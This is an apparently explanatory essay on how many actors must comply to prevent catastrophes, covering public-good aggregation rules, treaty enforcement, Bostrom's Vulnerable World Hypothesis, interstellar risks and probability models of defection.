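# Does preventing a catastrophe require everyone to comply, or only most?

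## What does it mean for a plan to need everyone?

Plans to prevent a catastrophe differ in how many of the people, companies or governments involved must comply. Suppose that 100 laboratories hold samples of a pathogen that would start a pandemic if it got out, and the plan is for all of them to keep it sealed. If one laboratory releases it, the pandemic starts, just as it would if none had complied. Now suppose instead that each laboratory pours a tonne of waste a year into a lake, which can take 60 tonnes a year before its water becomes undrinkable. A plan to stop the dumping works once 40 laboratories stop, and if 55 stop, up to 15 can start again without making the water undrinkable.

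Each laboratory is an actor, meaning someone whose decision can affect whether the catastrophe happens. Compliance is the share of actors who do what the plan asks, and a defector is an actor who does what the plan forbids. The pathogen plan needs 100 per cent compliance, while the lake plan needs 40 per cent, and any compliance above that is its margin.

Economists study both kinds of plan as ways of supplying a public good, a benefit that reaches everyone, including people who did nothing to provide it. Scott Barrett, an economist who works on treaties and disease eradication, explains in his chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006) that every country enjoys a global public good whether or not it contributes, so each has a reason to leave the contributing to others. Within a country, the state can overcome this problem through taxes and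 conscription, but there is no world government to impose them on states.

### Four ways for actions to combine

Each actor i puts effort xᵢ into safety, and everybody ends up with safety level X. Four formulas for computing X from the x's cover most of the cases that matter. In the table, each complier puts in one unit of effort, each defector puts in none, and the threshold T is 40. Full safety is 100 in the additive row and 1 in the others.

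| Rule | Formula | X if 99 of 100 comply | X if 1 of 100 complies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest-link | X = min(x₁, …, xₙ) | 0 | 0 |
| Threshold | X = 1 if x₁ + … + xₙ ≥ T, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Additive | X = x₁ + … + xₙ | 99 | 1 |
| Best-shot | X = max(x₁, …, xₙ) | 1 | 1 |

Disease eradication is the clearest real example of the weakest-link rule. As long as a disease survives in one country, it can return to all the others, so that country's failure undoes the whole effort.

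Sandler (2023), in *Global Public Goods*, illustrates the threshold rule with an early-warning system for disasters such as tsunamis, which provides benefits only after total contributions pass a set amount. Real thresholds are often less abrupt than the formula. *Preplay Losing Contracts* (2026) uses a model in which players get their money back if the group falls short, and contributions above the threshold improve the quality of the good. Safety is therefore zero below the threshold, jumps once the group reaches it, and increases with further contributions.

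Emissions of greenhouse gases and ozone-destroying chemicals follow the additive rule. A one-tonne cut counts the same wherever it happens, so no particular country has to make it. The best-shot rule fits the polio vaccines of Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin. An American charity, the March of Dimes, funded the research on both for domestic reasons, and the whole world then had the vaccines without any other country having to do anything.

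The terms weakest-link and best-shot go back to Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*. Economists had traditionally assumed that the amount of a public good was the sum of what people gave, but Hirshleifer described other possibilities. Under the weakest-link rule, each person looks after one link of a chain and so has a veto over the strength of the whole. Under the best-shot rule, the community needs a single prize, and one person's success is enough. He found that when people act separately, they undersupply the good less under the weakest-link rule than under the sum, and more under best-shot. Someone who slacks off in a chain lowers his own safety too, and can't rely on his neighbours' extra effort to make up for it. Hirshleifer used this to explain why people behave so unselfishly in disasters, when survival may depend on each person doing his duty.

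In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, the economist Hal Varian uses city walls to distinguish the formulas. If a city's defence depends on the total strength of one wall, the builders' efforts add up. If the enemy will come over at the lowest point, only the laziest builder's stretch counts. If the city has several walls, only the highest one counts.

Barrett's *Why Cooperate?* (2007) applied the scheme to relations between states, with separate chapters on single best efforts, weakest links and aggregate efforts. Anomaly (2009), reviewing the book, describes the result as a spectrum. A missile system to divert an asteroid is at one end, because one country could build it. Polio eradication is at the other end, and ozone and climate lie in between, where some or most nations are enough.

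That the cases form a spectrum is literally true of the mathematics. In a short correction to his original article, Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, wrote down a formula for the ground between sum and minimum:

X = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The contributions here are ordered from smallest to largest, and each w is a weight. The formula becomes the additive rule when every weight is one, and the weakest-link rule when the first weight is one and the rest are zero. If three actors contribute 2, 5 and 9, with weights of 1, ½ and ¼, then X is 6.75, and an extra unit from the least careful actor adds four times as much as an extra unit from the most careful. A plan like this doesn't strictly need everyone, but it depends much more on its least careful actors than on its most careful ones. I suspect a fair number of real plans that people describe as needing everyone are like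 this.

Whether every country must comply depends as much on the plan as on the danger. Preventing a bioterrorist attack is a weakest-link task, because a pathogen released in any one country threatens all of them. But a country that stockpiles vaccine against the same attack gains some protection whatever its neighbours do. Barrett, in his chapter for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods, expects governments to favour stockpiling for this reason. Countries faced a similar choice with smallpox. Each could control the disease at home by vaccinating indefinitely, or join in eradicating it everywhere and then stop vaccinating. Only eradication needed every country, but its attraction was that it would eventually end the expense of vaccination.

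### Starting, working and enforcing

Someone who objects that a plan needs everyone may mean that it can't start until everyone agrees, that it can't work unless everyone complies, or that nobody can enforce it without everyone's help. A plan can need everyone in one of these ways but not in another.

Treaties normally take effect once they reach a threshold of ratifications chosen by their drafters. The Montreal Protocol, for example, needed 11 ratifications from countries with two-thirds of world consumption of the ozone-destroying chemicals it covers. Reaching the threshold is little evidence that the plan will work. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases reached its threshold once Russia had ratified, and entered into force without the United States. Barrett judged in 2006 that, without the United States, the protocol would make no material difference to the concentration of greenhouse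 gases in the atmosphere.

Participation, the share of relevant actors who join a plan, is different from compliance. International law lets a state stay out of a treaty, but if it joins, other states expect it to comply. A government that foresees trouble complying therefore has a reason to become a holdout, an actor that declines to join. For this reason, Barrett wants analysts to treat joining and complying as one decision. Negotiators who ask for more tend to get fewer members, and they can often get every relevant state to join by asking for less.

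The number of countries bound by an agreement can be higher or lower than the number acting safely. In the late 1970s the United States, Belgium, Canada, Norway and Sweden banned ozone-destroying chemicals in aerosol cans, years before there was a treaty to join. High participation and good compliance are also weak evidence of safety when the rules require little, as in the SARS epidemic of 2002–03. China was bound by the International Health Regulations, which apply to every member of the World Health Organization that does not opt out. Its authorities kept the outbreak secret without breaking any reporting duty, because the regulations then required reports only of plague, cholera and yellow fever. SARS reached countries around the world within weeks.

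Enforcing a rule can take far fewer actors than must comply with it. Oil tankers once washed out their tanks at sea, and this routine flushing released more oil than accidental spills did. In the 1970s the MARPOL convention on pollution from ships introduced a requirement for separate ballast tanks, which port inspectors can easily check. Ports may turn away a tanker without them, and each port that does so makes such a tanker less useful to own. Once enough ports took part, owners had reason to conform wherever they were based, and Barrett describes compliance with the equipment rule as perfect.

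The Atlantic tuna convention was less successful. Its members, about 35 when Barrett wrote, imposed trade restrictions on states that undermined its catch limits. But they didn't control enough of the market, so a state with a big home market or buyers elsewhere could withstand the restrictions.

Both examples involve offences that go on for years, which gives a penalty time to work. But once a laboratory has released a pathogen, turning away its next shipment does not undo the damage. Where one act is enough to cause a catastrophe, enforcers have to be able to stop it beforehand, and that takes much more than the power to punish.

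### Counting heads and weighing capacity

Suppose a plan must restrain half of the factory capacity that causes a harm, and ten of 200 states own 70 per cent of that capacity. If the other 190 states join, participation is 95 per cent by number of states, but the plan falls well short because its members control only 30 per cent of capacity. If only the ten join, participation is 5 per cent and the plan succeeds.

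The remedy is to weight each actor by its share of the relevant capacity. If wᵢ is actor i's share, and pᵢ is 1 if it joins and 0 if it doesn't, then weighted participation is w₁p₁ + … + wₙpₙ. Sandler lists a weighted sum as a separate rule, with the control of an Ebola outbreak as an example, and notes that countries with larger impacts have a stronger incentive to act. On climate, Anomaly remarks that Monaco and Montenegro emit too little to make a significant difference. Participation in MARPOL was much higher by weight than by headcount in November 2003, when its 127 parties made up roughly two-thirds of the world's states but had almost 97 per cent of world shipping tonnage.

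When actors carry different weights, a plan that seems to need only most of them can need one in particular. In the lake example, where the limit is 60 tonnes, if one laboratory produces 61 of the 100 tonnes, the water goes bad even if the other 99 laboratories stop dumping. The large laboratory is then pivotal, meaning that its choice alone decides whether the plan succeeds, given what the others do. This makes it a veto-holder, even though the rule is still a threshold.

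In weakest-link problems, every actor with enough capacity to cause the catastrophe counts equally, and weighting them by capacity is a mistake. A laboratory with one freezer can release a pathogen as thoroughly as a laboratory with fifty, so restraining the laboratories that hold 99.9 per cent of the world's freezers may not prevent a catastrophe.

### Who counts, and why the number can grow

The relevant actors are those whose decisions can affect the outcome, who may not be the ones who sign an agreement. A government may promise on behalf of laboratories it doesn't supervise. It may also intend to comply but lack the means. Some poor countries, for example, stood to gain from eliminating smallpox but could not have done so without outside help. This problem calls for money and training rather than the inducements or force needed for those who refuse to comply. Even full human compliance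 may not be enough. Health officials abandoned the attempt to eradicate yellow fever after researchers found the disease in monkeys in the border regions of Brazil.

The set also changes over time, sometimes because of the plan itself. If a fisheries agreement succeeds, the recovering stock attracts fleets from countries that never joined, and members' own vessels can re-register under an outsider's flag. When countries cut pollution, their industries' costs rise and production may move to countries that haven't made cuts, an effect economists call trade leakage. A membership that covered nearly all capacity at signing can cover much less of it ten years later. Coverage can also shrink for reasons unrelated to the plan, as falling costs let more people acquire the capacity. The philosopher Nick Bostrom classes dangerous technologies partly by how few people it would take to cause a disaster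 with them.

Whether adding actors makes a system less reliable depends on how their efforts combine. Varian models actors who value reliability equally but have different costs of effort. Let P(x) be the chance that the system works at effort x, which rises more slowly as effort grows, and let cᵢ be actor i's cost per unit of effort. In a weakest-link system, x is the lowest effort, and actors deciding separately settle where P′(x) = max cᵢ, so the actor with the highest cost sets the level for all. In an additive system, x is the total effort, and they settle where P′(x) = min cᵢ, so the actor with the lowest cost does the work. Adding actors from the same mixed population tends to raise the highest cost and lower the lowest, so weakest-link systems tend to become less reliable as they grow, while additive systems tend to become more reliable. If all actors have the same cost, Varian finds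 that adding more doesn't change reliability in either system.

Whether a plan needs everyone can depend on who counts as "everyone". In Vision of Earth's *Cooperate or perish*, Ben Harack argues that artificial intelligence, nanotechnology and biotechnology may each create weakest-link risks, and that averting them would take the active participation of "every major player". Participation by every major player is not enough if small players can also cause the catastrophe. If only major players can cause it, "everyone" may mean a handful of governments and companies. Which is true depends on the technology, and the answer can change as the technology gets cheaper.

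Some plans to prevent a catastrophe fail as soon as one actor defects, while others work as long as most of the actors who matter comply. Anyone assessing a plan has to ask which kind it is, what makes it that kind, how much safer full compliance would be than compliance by most, and whether the plan could be changed to survive a few holdouts. Proposals to slow or halt the development of advanced AI raise the same questions, as well as the practical question of who would have to agree and what would happen if one of them refused.

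## Which catastrophes can a single actor cause?

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) sorts dangerous technologies into types that indicate fairly directly how much compliance a plan needs. The hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world first gets much better at policing individuals and governing states. Devastation means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it's false.

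Much of the argument in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" rests on what Nick Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, the few actors who would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves. Because punishment doesn't deter them, a plan to prevent catastrophe can't count on their compliance and has to catch them in time or keep the means out of their reach.

### When individuals can do it

A Type-1 vulnerability is a technology so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual would very probably devastate civilization with it. Bostrom's main example, "easy nukes", is an alternative history in which anyone can cause a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. This is partly why only nine states have nuclear weapons.

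In easy nukes, one person can't end civilization, because one bomb ruins only one city. Bostrom expects devastation because hundreds of people would each ruin at least one city, without needing to coordinate. This makes it a threshold problem, with a threshold extremely close to full compliance. If 300 ruined cities were enough, one defector in every 27 million of the world's eight billion people could cause the catastrophe. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the residual, which would be over 8,000 people.

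Whether a catastrophe takes 300 attackers or one still matters a great deal to the police. If 8,000 people each tried to bomb a city and the authorities stopped 97 per cent of them, the world would lose 240 cities and civilization might just survive. In "moderately easy bio-doom", a semi-skilled team of five needs a year to make a biological agent, and a single release kills billions. The same 8,000 people could form 1,600 teams, and stopping 97 per cent of those teams would allow 48 releases. Bostrom thinks civilization would probably be gone within a few years.

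He compares this with "moderately easy nukes", in which a similar team also spends a year building one bomb of a few kilotons. He doubts that this would count as a civilizational vulnerability. The attackers need about the same skill and effort in both scenarios, but only the pathogen copies itself. In most of the real single-actor cases, the damage also spreads by itself.

Bostrom writes that if one malicious release could start a pandemic that killed billions, it would be "unacceptable if even a single state" failed to set up the machinery to prevent it. To its neighbours, he argues, a state that refused on privacy grounds would be like a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists, even if it governed itself well otherwise. His plan requires every state to take part and to stop virtually every attempt inside its borders.

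### Ordinary motives and honest mistakes

Type-2 vulnerabilities don't depend on fanatics. They arise when a technology gives ordinary actors a reason to do something destructive.

In a Type-2a vulnerability, the actors are few and powerful. Bostrom's example is a "safe first strike". During the Cold War, missile submarines gave each superpower a way to hit back after an attack, so neither could expect to gain by attacking first. Bostrom imagines that submarines are instead easy to track and missile launches are hard to detect. The side that strikes first would then survive more or less unscathed, and fear of being struck first could push both sides into war. A single state can cause this catastrophe, so preventing it requires every state with the capability to hold back.

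But there may be only two such states, and governments, unlike the apocalyptic residual, respond to incentives. Bostrom thinks that even a few powerful states becoming more peaceable could help a lot, and that the danger would be much less alarming if the rivals felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do. A plan that requires two governments to cooperate could well be easier to carry out than one that requires half of humanity to.

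A single actor cannot cause the catastrophe in a type-2b vulnerability. In Bostrom's hypothetical "worse global warming", the climate is several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases than in reality, and temperatures are heading for a rise of 15 or 20 degrees. No single emitter can cause or prevent the disaster. Dangerous emissions take time to build up, and governments can penalize polluters afterwards, so Bostrom considers it "tolerable if a few of them slip through the cracks".

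Bostrom also gives a numerical example. Imagine an action, open to almost everyone, that saves each person who takes it some fraction of their yearly income, but devastates civilization if half the world's population takes it. Preventing the disaster requires just over half of people to comply. Even that may be hard to achieve, because Bostrom guesses that a saving of less than 1 per cent of income might tempt half of humanity. If people became twice as altruistic, so that it took a saving of 2 per cent instead of 1 to tempt half of them, this would avert disaster only for technologies that save people between 1 and 2 per cent of their income.

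Bostrom adds that an effective global institution could compel every state to do its part in such a case. But prevention doesn't require every state to comply. If a few polluters can keep polluting without causing the catastrophe, so can a few small states, though a very large one could make the difference.

In a Type-0 vulnerability, a technology carries a hidden risk, and people who have taken reasonable care cause devastation by accident, without bad intentions or rivalry. Before the first atomic test in 1945, the Manhattan Project's scientists calculated whether a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere. In 1954, American scientists calculated that a thermonuclear test called Castle Bravo would yield 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two lithium isotopes in the bomb would contribute nothing. Bostrom regards it as lucky that the mistake was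 in the Castle Bravo calculation rather than the one about the atmosphere.

Bostrom's clearest example of Type-0 is "surprising strangelets", in which a physics experiment starts a reaction that turns the Earth into strange matter, a hypothetical form of matter that converts ordinary matter on contact. The planet would be lost even if everybody obeyed every safety rule, because the rules allowed the experiment. If somebody notices the danger in time, everyone able to run the experiment has to refrain. Bostrom points out that one cautious pioneer achieves little if many incautious ones follow.

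| Type | Example | Defectors needed for devastation | Compliance needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moderately easy bio-doom | One team of five | Everyone |
| 1 | Easy nukes | Hundreds of individuals | All but a few hundred people |
| 2a | Safe first strike | One powerful state | Every state with the capability |
| 2b | Action with a small private gain | Half the world's population | Just over half |
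| 0 | Surprising strangelets | One experimenter who means no harm | Everyone able to run the experiment, once someone knows of the danger |

### How much would fewer attackers help?

Bostrom estimates that halving the "apocalyptic residual", the people who would want to use a Type-1 vulnerability, would cut the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. If a programme reduced the number of would-be attackers from 8,000 to 4,000, there would still be more than enough to cause devastation if it took one attacker, or 300. The programme would make a difference only if the number needed were between 4,000 and 8,000.

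How likely that is depends on what one expects of a technology that nobody has invented yet. Bostrom suggests spreading the probability roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale. The number of attackers needed is then as likely to be between 1 and 10 as between 10 and 100, or between 100 and 1,000. If the possible numbers cover k orders of magnitude, each factor of ten gets 1/k of the probability. Halving covers a factor of two, and the logarithm of 2 is about 0.30, so:

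share of the risk that halving removes = 0.30/k

This is 10 per cent when k = 3 and 5 per cent when k = 6, which matches Bostrom's range. Cutting the residual by nine-tenths removes 1/k of the risk, or between a sixth and a third.

The formula assumes that the number of attackers needed is no larger than the present residual, the people who are both willing and able to attack. One reason for this limit is that a technology that needs more attackers than exist isn't a Type-1 vulnerability. But then k is the logarithm of the number of people in the residual, and Bostrom's estimate that halving this number removes 5 to 10 per cent of the risk implies that there are between a thousand and a million of them. If there are only 100, halving the number removes 15 per cent of the risk, and if there are ten, it removes 30 per cent.

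In his own illustration, he supposes that a technology that lets an average person kill at least a million people is about equally likely to let that person kill a million, ten million, a hundred million, a billion, or everyone. The number of attackers needed to kill 15 per cent of eight billion people would then be 1,200, 120, 12, two or one. Cutting the number of would-be attackers from 8,000 to 4,000 would leave enough in all five cases, so the risk wouldn't fall.

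The logarithmic scale is a way of expressing ignorance, and other assumptions give very different results. If the number of attackers needed were equally likely to be any number from 1 to 8,000, halving the residual would halve the risk. But that assumption gives only a 1 in 8,000 chance that one attacker is enough, which is hard to believe given that pathogens spread by themselves. If most of the technologies worth worrying about also spread by themselves, one attacker will usually be enough, and halving the residual will reduce the risk even less than Bostrom estimates. It would still about double the average time before the first attack, which is useful if a vaccine is on the way.

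Much depends on how many people are both willing and able to cause mass destruction, and nobody knows that number. Bostrom argues that because people vary so much, some small fraction will choose any given act, however immoral or self-defeating. He also cites Al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, both of which sought nuclear and biological weapons.

Neither group came anywhere near devastating civilization. Perhaps mass destruction is harder than it looks, the people drawn to it are bad at it, or existing safeguards work better than people think. Many who threaten it also want something in return, so they might be deterred or bargained with. Those who want destruction for its own sake are probably far rarer, and they may struggle to recruit four competent colleagues for a year's work. This is a fairly good reply to moderately easy bio-doom but a weaker one to easy nukes, where a loner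 with no particular talent could cause mass destruction in an afternoon.

Screening could also work while a dangerous technique is new. Bostrom notes that using such a technique may at first take specialist training and a certain type of laboratory. Vetting the staff of these laboratories could noticeably reduce the risk for the first few years, because the people who need to comply are few and easy to identify.

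### Is the world really like this?

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that small groups are becoming more dangerous. In a blog post also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Hanson (2018) wrote that he had yet to see a data series showing such a trend for guns, bombs, poisons, germs or hacking. He quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who looked for a trend in the damage that small actors do and found no strong one. Weapons improved at an accelerating rate up to the hydrogen bomb on a standard index of lethality. But Sandberg found that a nuclear weapon and an AK-47 rifle are about equally lethal per dollar, and that the heavier weapons need large support teams.

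If Hanson is right, the actors who can devastate civilization are still mostly states, and plans that need every individual to comply address a problem that doesn't exist yet. But even if the damage one person can do has not grown much so far, that is poor evidence about what a future discovery might allow. In Bostrom's alternative history, where nuclear weapons are easy to make, past trends would have given no sign of danger until the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933.

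*Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen 2023) describes an imaginary planet whose air is carbon dioxide, which smothers fires, and whose sand is magnesium grains with a thin inert coating. The inhabitants might hardly know what fire is. But magnesium burns hot enough to pull oxygen out of carbon dioxide, so anyone who learned enough chemistry to make an intense spark and a little oxygen could set the whole surface alight. The danger would seem absurd until the inhabitants discovered the chemistry, and by then the fire would be trivially easy to start.

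Nielsen calls such things "recipes for ruin". He contrasts Bostrom's hypothesis with a Friendly World Hypothesis, which holds that civilization is extremely unlikely ever to come across one that makes its end nearly inevitable. He sees a range of positions between the two and doesn't claim to know where the truth lies, but he argues that the laws of physics alone can't settle it. For instance, whether a pathogen can start a pandemic also depends on how well existing immune systems can make antibodies against it. If he is right, the number of defectors a plan can tolerate isn't fixed either, since a good vaccine could mean that causing a pandemic takes many releases of a pathogen instead of one.

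Bostrom says little about who belongs to the apocalyptic residual. Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, objects to treating it as a fixed list of people and wants researchers to study which experiences lead people into it. He suggests that experience of totalitarianism is an important one. His example is Ye Wenjie, from Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. A fictional case can't show how common this path is, so the suggestion needs testing against real ones. By the logarithmic argument, preventing such experiences would also bring only a modest benefit unless the residual is small or prevention removes most of it.

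Ćirković also proposes mapping possible technologies in advance, so that governments can find the dangerous ones before anybody develops them. That could help with Type-0 risks in particular, since their danger comes from ignorance. It might backfire for Type-1 risks. Nielsen compares recipes for ruin to demons in folk stories, which people can summon just by saying their names, and a good map would identify many of these recipes.

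### The price of universal compliance

Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what near-perfect policing might involve. Everyone would wear a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones, software would analyse the recordings in real time, and officers would step in when it flagged something suspicious. He calculates that the system could cover the whole world for less than 1 per cent of global output if it cost about $140 per person per year.

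He says the hypothesis gives a reason for stronger surveillance and global governance, with a strength roughly proportional to the chance that the hypothesis is true. Critics often take this as a recommendation, but he doesn't judge whether that reason outweighs the serious ones he lists against. Surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and leave people with unpopular beliefs nowhere to hide. A world government with a bad ideology might last indefinitely, because no other country would be left to show that something else works better. The argument supports only the capacity to suppress acts that almost everybody condemns and to solve coordination problems between states that would otherwise end in devastation. He allows that one dominant superpower could do the coordinating by imposing a scheme on the rest of the world in an emergency.

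Bostrom says almost nothing about the downsides of stronger governance because he considers them well known. Hanson replies that anyone who looks for new benefits of governance in extreme futures should look for new dangers there too. He also worries that, as lawyers say, "bad cases make bad law", and that nobody can sensibly weigh an unlikely disaster that would justify more government against one that would justify less. Ćirković adds that expanded policing could radicalize people. If so, a scheme meant to secure everyone's compliance would also produce new defectors.

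Bostrom argues that waiting for a specific danger to appear before building a surveillance system may leave too little time. Such a system takes years to build, but a blogger might explain how to turn a published laboratory result into a weapon, leaving only hours or days to respond. He considers building the system in advance and leaving it mostly switched off, but concedes that this still makes oppression more likely.

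Less burdensome measures can address some of the risk. For example, instead of letting anybody buy a machine that synthesizes DNA, governments could have a few closely monitored companies provide synthesis as a service. The companies would still have to be reliable, but that is much easier to achieve than good behaviour from everyone who might have bought a machine.

### A galaxy with many places to fail

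In the most extreme version of the problem, a disaster could spread between star systems by itself. Jordan Stone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives examples including strange matter and self-replicating machines programmed to destroy civilizations. He argues that people overlook such disasters when they say settling space would protect humanity because an asteroid or a nuclear war can ruin only one planet at a time.

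Vacuum decay is the hardest of these catastrophes to defend against. Empty space may be metastable, meaning that it would settle into a more stable state if disturbed enough. A region that did so would expand at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything it reached, with almost no warning. An act in one star system could therefore end civilization in all of them, and Stone argues that over billions of years such an act would almost certainly occur in some system.

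In a reply to Stone, the philosopher Toby Ord set out the trade-off in a simple model. Each planet has a 10 per cent chance per century of destroying its own civilization and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying everyone's. Survivors can resettle lost planets, so local disasters end civilization only if they strike every planet in the same century. For a small number of planets n, the total risk per century is roughly:

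0.1ⁿ + n/1,000,000

In Ord's example, the risk is about 10 per cent per century with one planet and about 1 per cent with two. It is lowest at around six planets, at 7 in a million. Beyond that, each new planet adds more danger than protection, and with a million planets the risk is about 63 per cent. Ord chose the numbers arbitrarily, but the overall pattern doesn't depend much on them. Extra settlements help against local disasters, but each independent one is another actor that has to comply.

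Stone concludes that a galactic government would have to spread at least as fast as the settlers, be impossible to overthrow or evade, know every route to such a disaster, detect anyone following one, and be able to stop them. It would also have to bring any alien civilizations into the system. He remarks that several of these conditions basically describe God. Scientific American's *How to Avoid a Cosmic Catastrophe* proposes an interstellar "Planck Collider Treaty" modelled on the 1963 ban on nuclear tests. But a test ban can do some good with three signatories, whereas a collider treaty would leave everyone exposed to any capable civilization that stayed out.

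It is very uncertain whether the danger is real. For *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay* (2025), Stone, Saleh and colleagues approached 105 researchers and got 20 replies. The average estimate that the vacuum is metastable was 45.6 per cent, with answers ranging from about zero to 95. Eleven of the 20 put the chance that arbitrarily advanced technology could trigger decay in a metastable vacuum at zero, and five put it at 90 per cent or more. Stone and colleagues give the average as 18.8 per cent, but this is inconsistent with the five high answers, which alone would bring it above 22. Either way, the average is not very informative when the answers are so divided. Stone and colleagues also stress that their results have no bearing on the safety of present-day colliders.

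Four of the respondents who answered zero argued that anything that could trigger decay would have done so already, because the early universe was so hot and dense and 13.7 billion years have passed since. Nielsen objects to arguments of this form in general, because natural processes arrange matter at random and produce only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements, while someone who understands the physics can go straight to the dangerous one. The absence of decay so far is reassuring if decay depends only on reaching a certain energy, but it is much weaker evidence of safety if decay takes a special arrangement of matter.

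The respondents at the other end assumed that a sufficiently advanced civilization can do anything physics allows. Lukas Finnveden, replying to Stone on the forum, points out that physics can describe things no civilization could make, such as a black hole of 10¹⁰⁰ kilograms, since the observable universe contains only about 10⁵³ kilograms. Finnveden also suspects that defenders would have the advantage in most space conflicts, and he and another commenter, Buck, expect that settlers could take AI monitors along to enforce the rules.

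In a sequel, *Introduction to the Vulnerable Universe Hypothesis*, Stone puts the chance that such risks are real and could destroy a galactic civilization at anywhere from 20 to 70 per cent, depending on the day. He attributes the danger to having many powerful actors who act independently, and it shrinks if any of those conditions no longer holds. Settlements might converge on the same values, or at least on not destroying the universe. A cap on resources could keep each settlement below the energy needed to trigger a disaster, but several could pool their resources, and whoever enforced the cap would need enough power to be a danger too.

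Ord suggests ways to limit the number of actors who could cause a catastrophe. Some star systems could hold only machines that gather energy, and others could hold people who live with simple technology or in virtual worlds that keep them from affecting anything outside. A galaxy may be only as safe as its most irresponsible star system, so more settlements can mean more danger. Ord doubts that a larger population adds to the danger in the same way, because a well-governed system can be much safer than its most irresponsible citizen.

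## How fast does risk fall as compliance rises?

When any one of a group of actors can cause a catastrophe, each extra complier makes everyone safer, but not by the same amount. Suppose that every actor who hasn't committed to the plan has the same chance p of defecting, that they decide independently, and that committed actors never defect. One uncommitted actor holds back with probability 1 − p, so n of them all hold back with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and the risk of catastrophe is:

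risk = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The table applies this to 100 actors, each with a 5 per cent chance of defecting while uncommitted.

| Actors who comply | Actors still uncommitted | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 99.4% |
| 50 | 50 | 92.3% |
| 90 | 10 | 40.1% |
| 99 | 1 | 5% |
| 100 | 0 | 0% |

The first 50 actors to commit reduce the risk by only 7 percentage points, while the last ten reduce it by 40, because one actor's restraint makes a difference only if nobody else defects. When none of the 100 actors has committed, the chance that the other 99 all hold back is 0.6 per cent, so the first to commit reduces the risk by 0.03 of a percentage point. The last reduces it by 5 points, about 160 times as much.

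The curve is this lopsided only because the plan starts with five expected defectors (100 × 0.05). If each actor's chance of defecting were 0.1 per cent, the risk would be 9.5 per cent with nobody committed, 4.9 per cent with half committed and 1 per cent with all but ten committed. The risk falls in nearly a straight line because, when the expected number of defectors is small, the risk is roughly equal to that number. So even where one defector is enough to cause the catastrophe, compliance by half the actors can remove about half the risk if defection is rare to begin with.

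### When it takes many defectors

In a threshold problem, let k be the number of defectors needed for a catastrophe. The chance that exactly j of the n actors defect is C(n, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, where C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick j actors out of n. The risk is the sum of these chances for every j from k up to n. If it takes 20 defectors out of 100, the results are:

| Each actor's chance of defecting | Risk if 20 must defect | Risk if one is enough |
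|---|---|---|
| 30% | 99% | almost 100% |
| 25% | 90% | almost 100% |
| 20% | 54% | almost 100% |
| 15% | 11% | almost 100% |
| 10% | 0.2% | almost 100% |

Suppose 100 actors decide independently whether to comply, and it takes at least 20 defectors to cause a catastrophe. Halving each actor's chance of defecting, from 20 to 10 per cent, turns a worse-than-even risk into a very small one. If 81 actors reliably comply, the risk is zero whatever the other 19 do. But if one defector is enough, the same halving barely reduces the risk, because ten actors would still defect on average.

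The 0.2 per cent figure may not be reliable. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) points out that a calculated risk is correct only if the argument behind it is sound, and that the chance of a flawed argument can be much larger than the calculated risk. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that the model of the 100 actors is wrong, and that the risk is 20 per cent if it is. The overall risk is then about 1.2 per cent, six times the calculated figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the model is wrong.

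### How long does the danger last?

So far each actor has had one chance to defect. For a danger that lasts for years, the useful quantity is the hazard rate, the chance per year that the catastrophe occurs, given that it hasn't occurred yet. If each of n actors has a yearly hazard h, the risk over T years is:

risk = 1 − (1 − h)ⁿᵀ

If twenty actors each have a 1 per cent chance per year of causing a catastrophe, the risk over ten years is 86.6 per cent. If 18 of them comply, the other two create a risk of 18.2 per cent over ten years. Over a hundred years, those two create a risk of 86.6 per cent, the same as twenty actors in ten years, because both cases involve 200 actor-years of exposure.

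Compliance by a large majority can be enough for a temporary danger but not for a permanent one. If 19 of the 20 comply, the remaining holdout still leaves a 63 per cent risk over a century. For a permanent danger, their compliance mainly delays the point at which catastrophe becomes more likely than not, from about three and a half years to 69.

Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, applied the same formula to people able to make a pathogen that ends technical civilization. The median time until the first such attack is roughly 0.7/(n × h), where n is the number of capable people and h is the chance per year that each of them acts, so doubling either one halves the time. As a rough estimate of n, he counted about 180,000 scientists who had written at least five papers indexed under "genetic techniques" between 2008 and 2015. *On the Unimportance of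 Superintelligence* (2021) calculates that if each of them had a one-in-a-million chance per year of creating such a pathogen, civilization's median lifespan would be 3.8 years, compared with 251 years if there were 2,755 capable actors.

These figures are not forecasts. They assume the one-in-a-million rate, and Sotos says that far fewer than 180,000 people actually engineer organisms. But the time can be shorter than the formula gives, because the formula assumes a fixed number of actors. Sotos calculates that a median of 600 years falls to about 190 if the number of capable actors grows by 1 per cent a year. So if a technology is spreading, more and more people have to comply just to hold the risk steady.

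### What is a delay worth?

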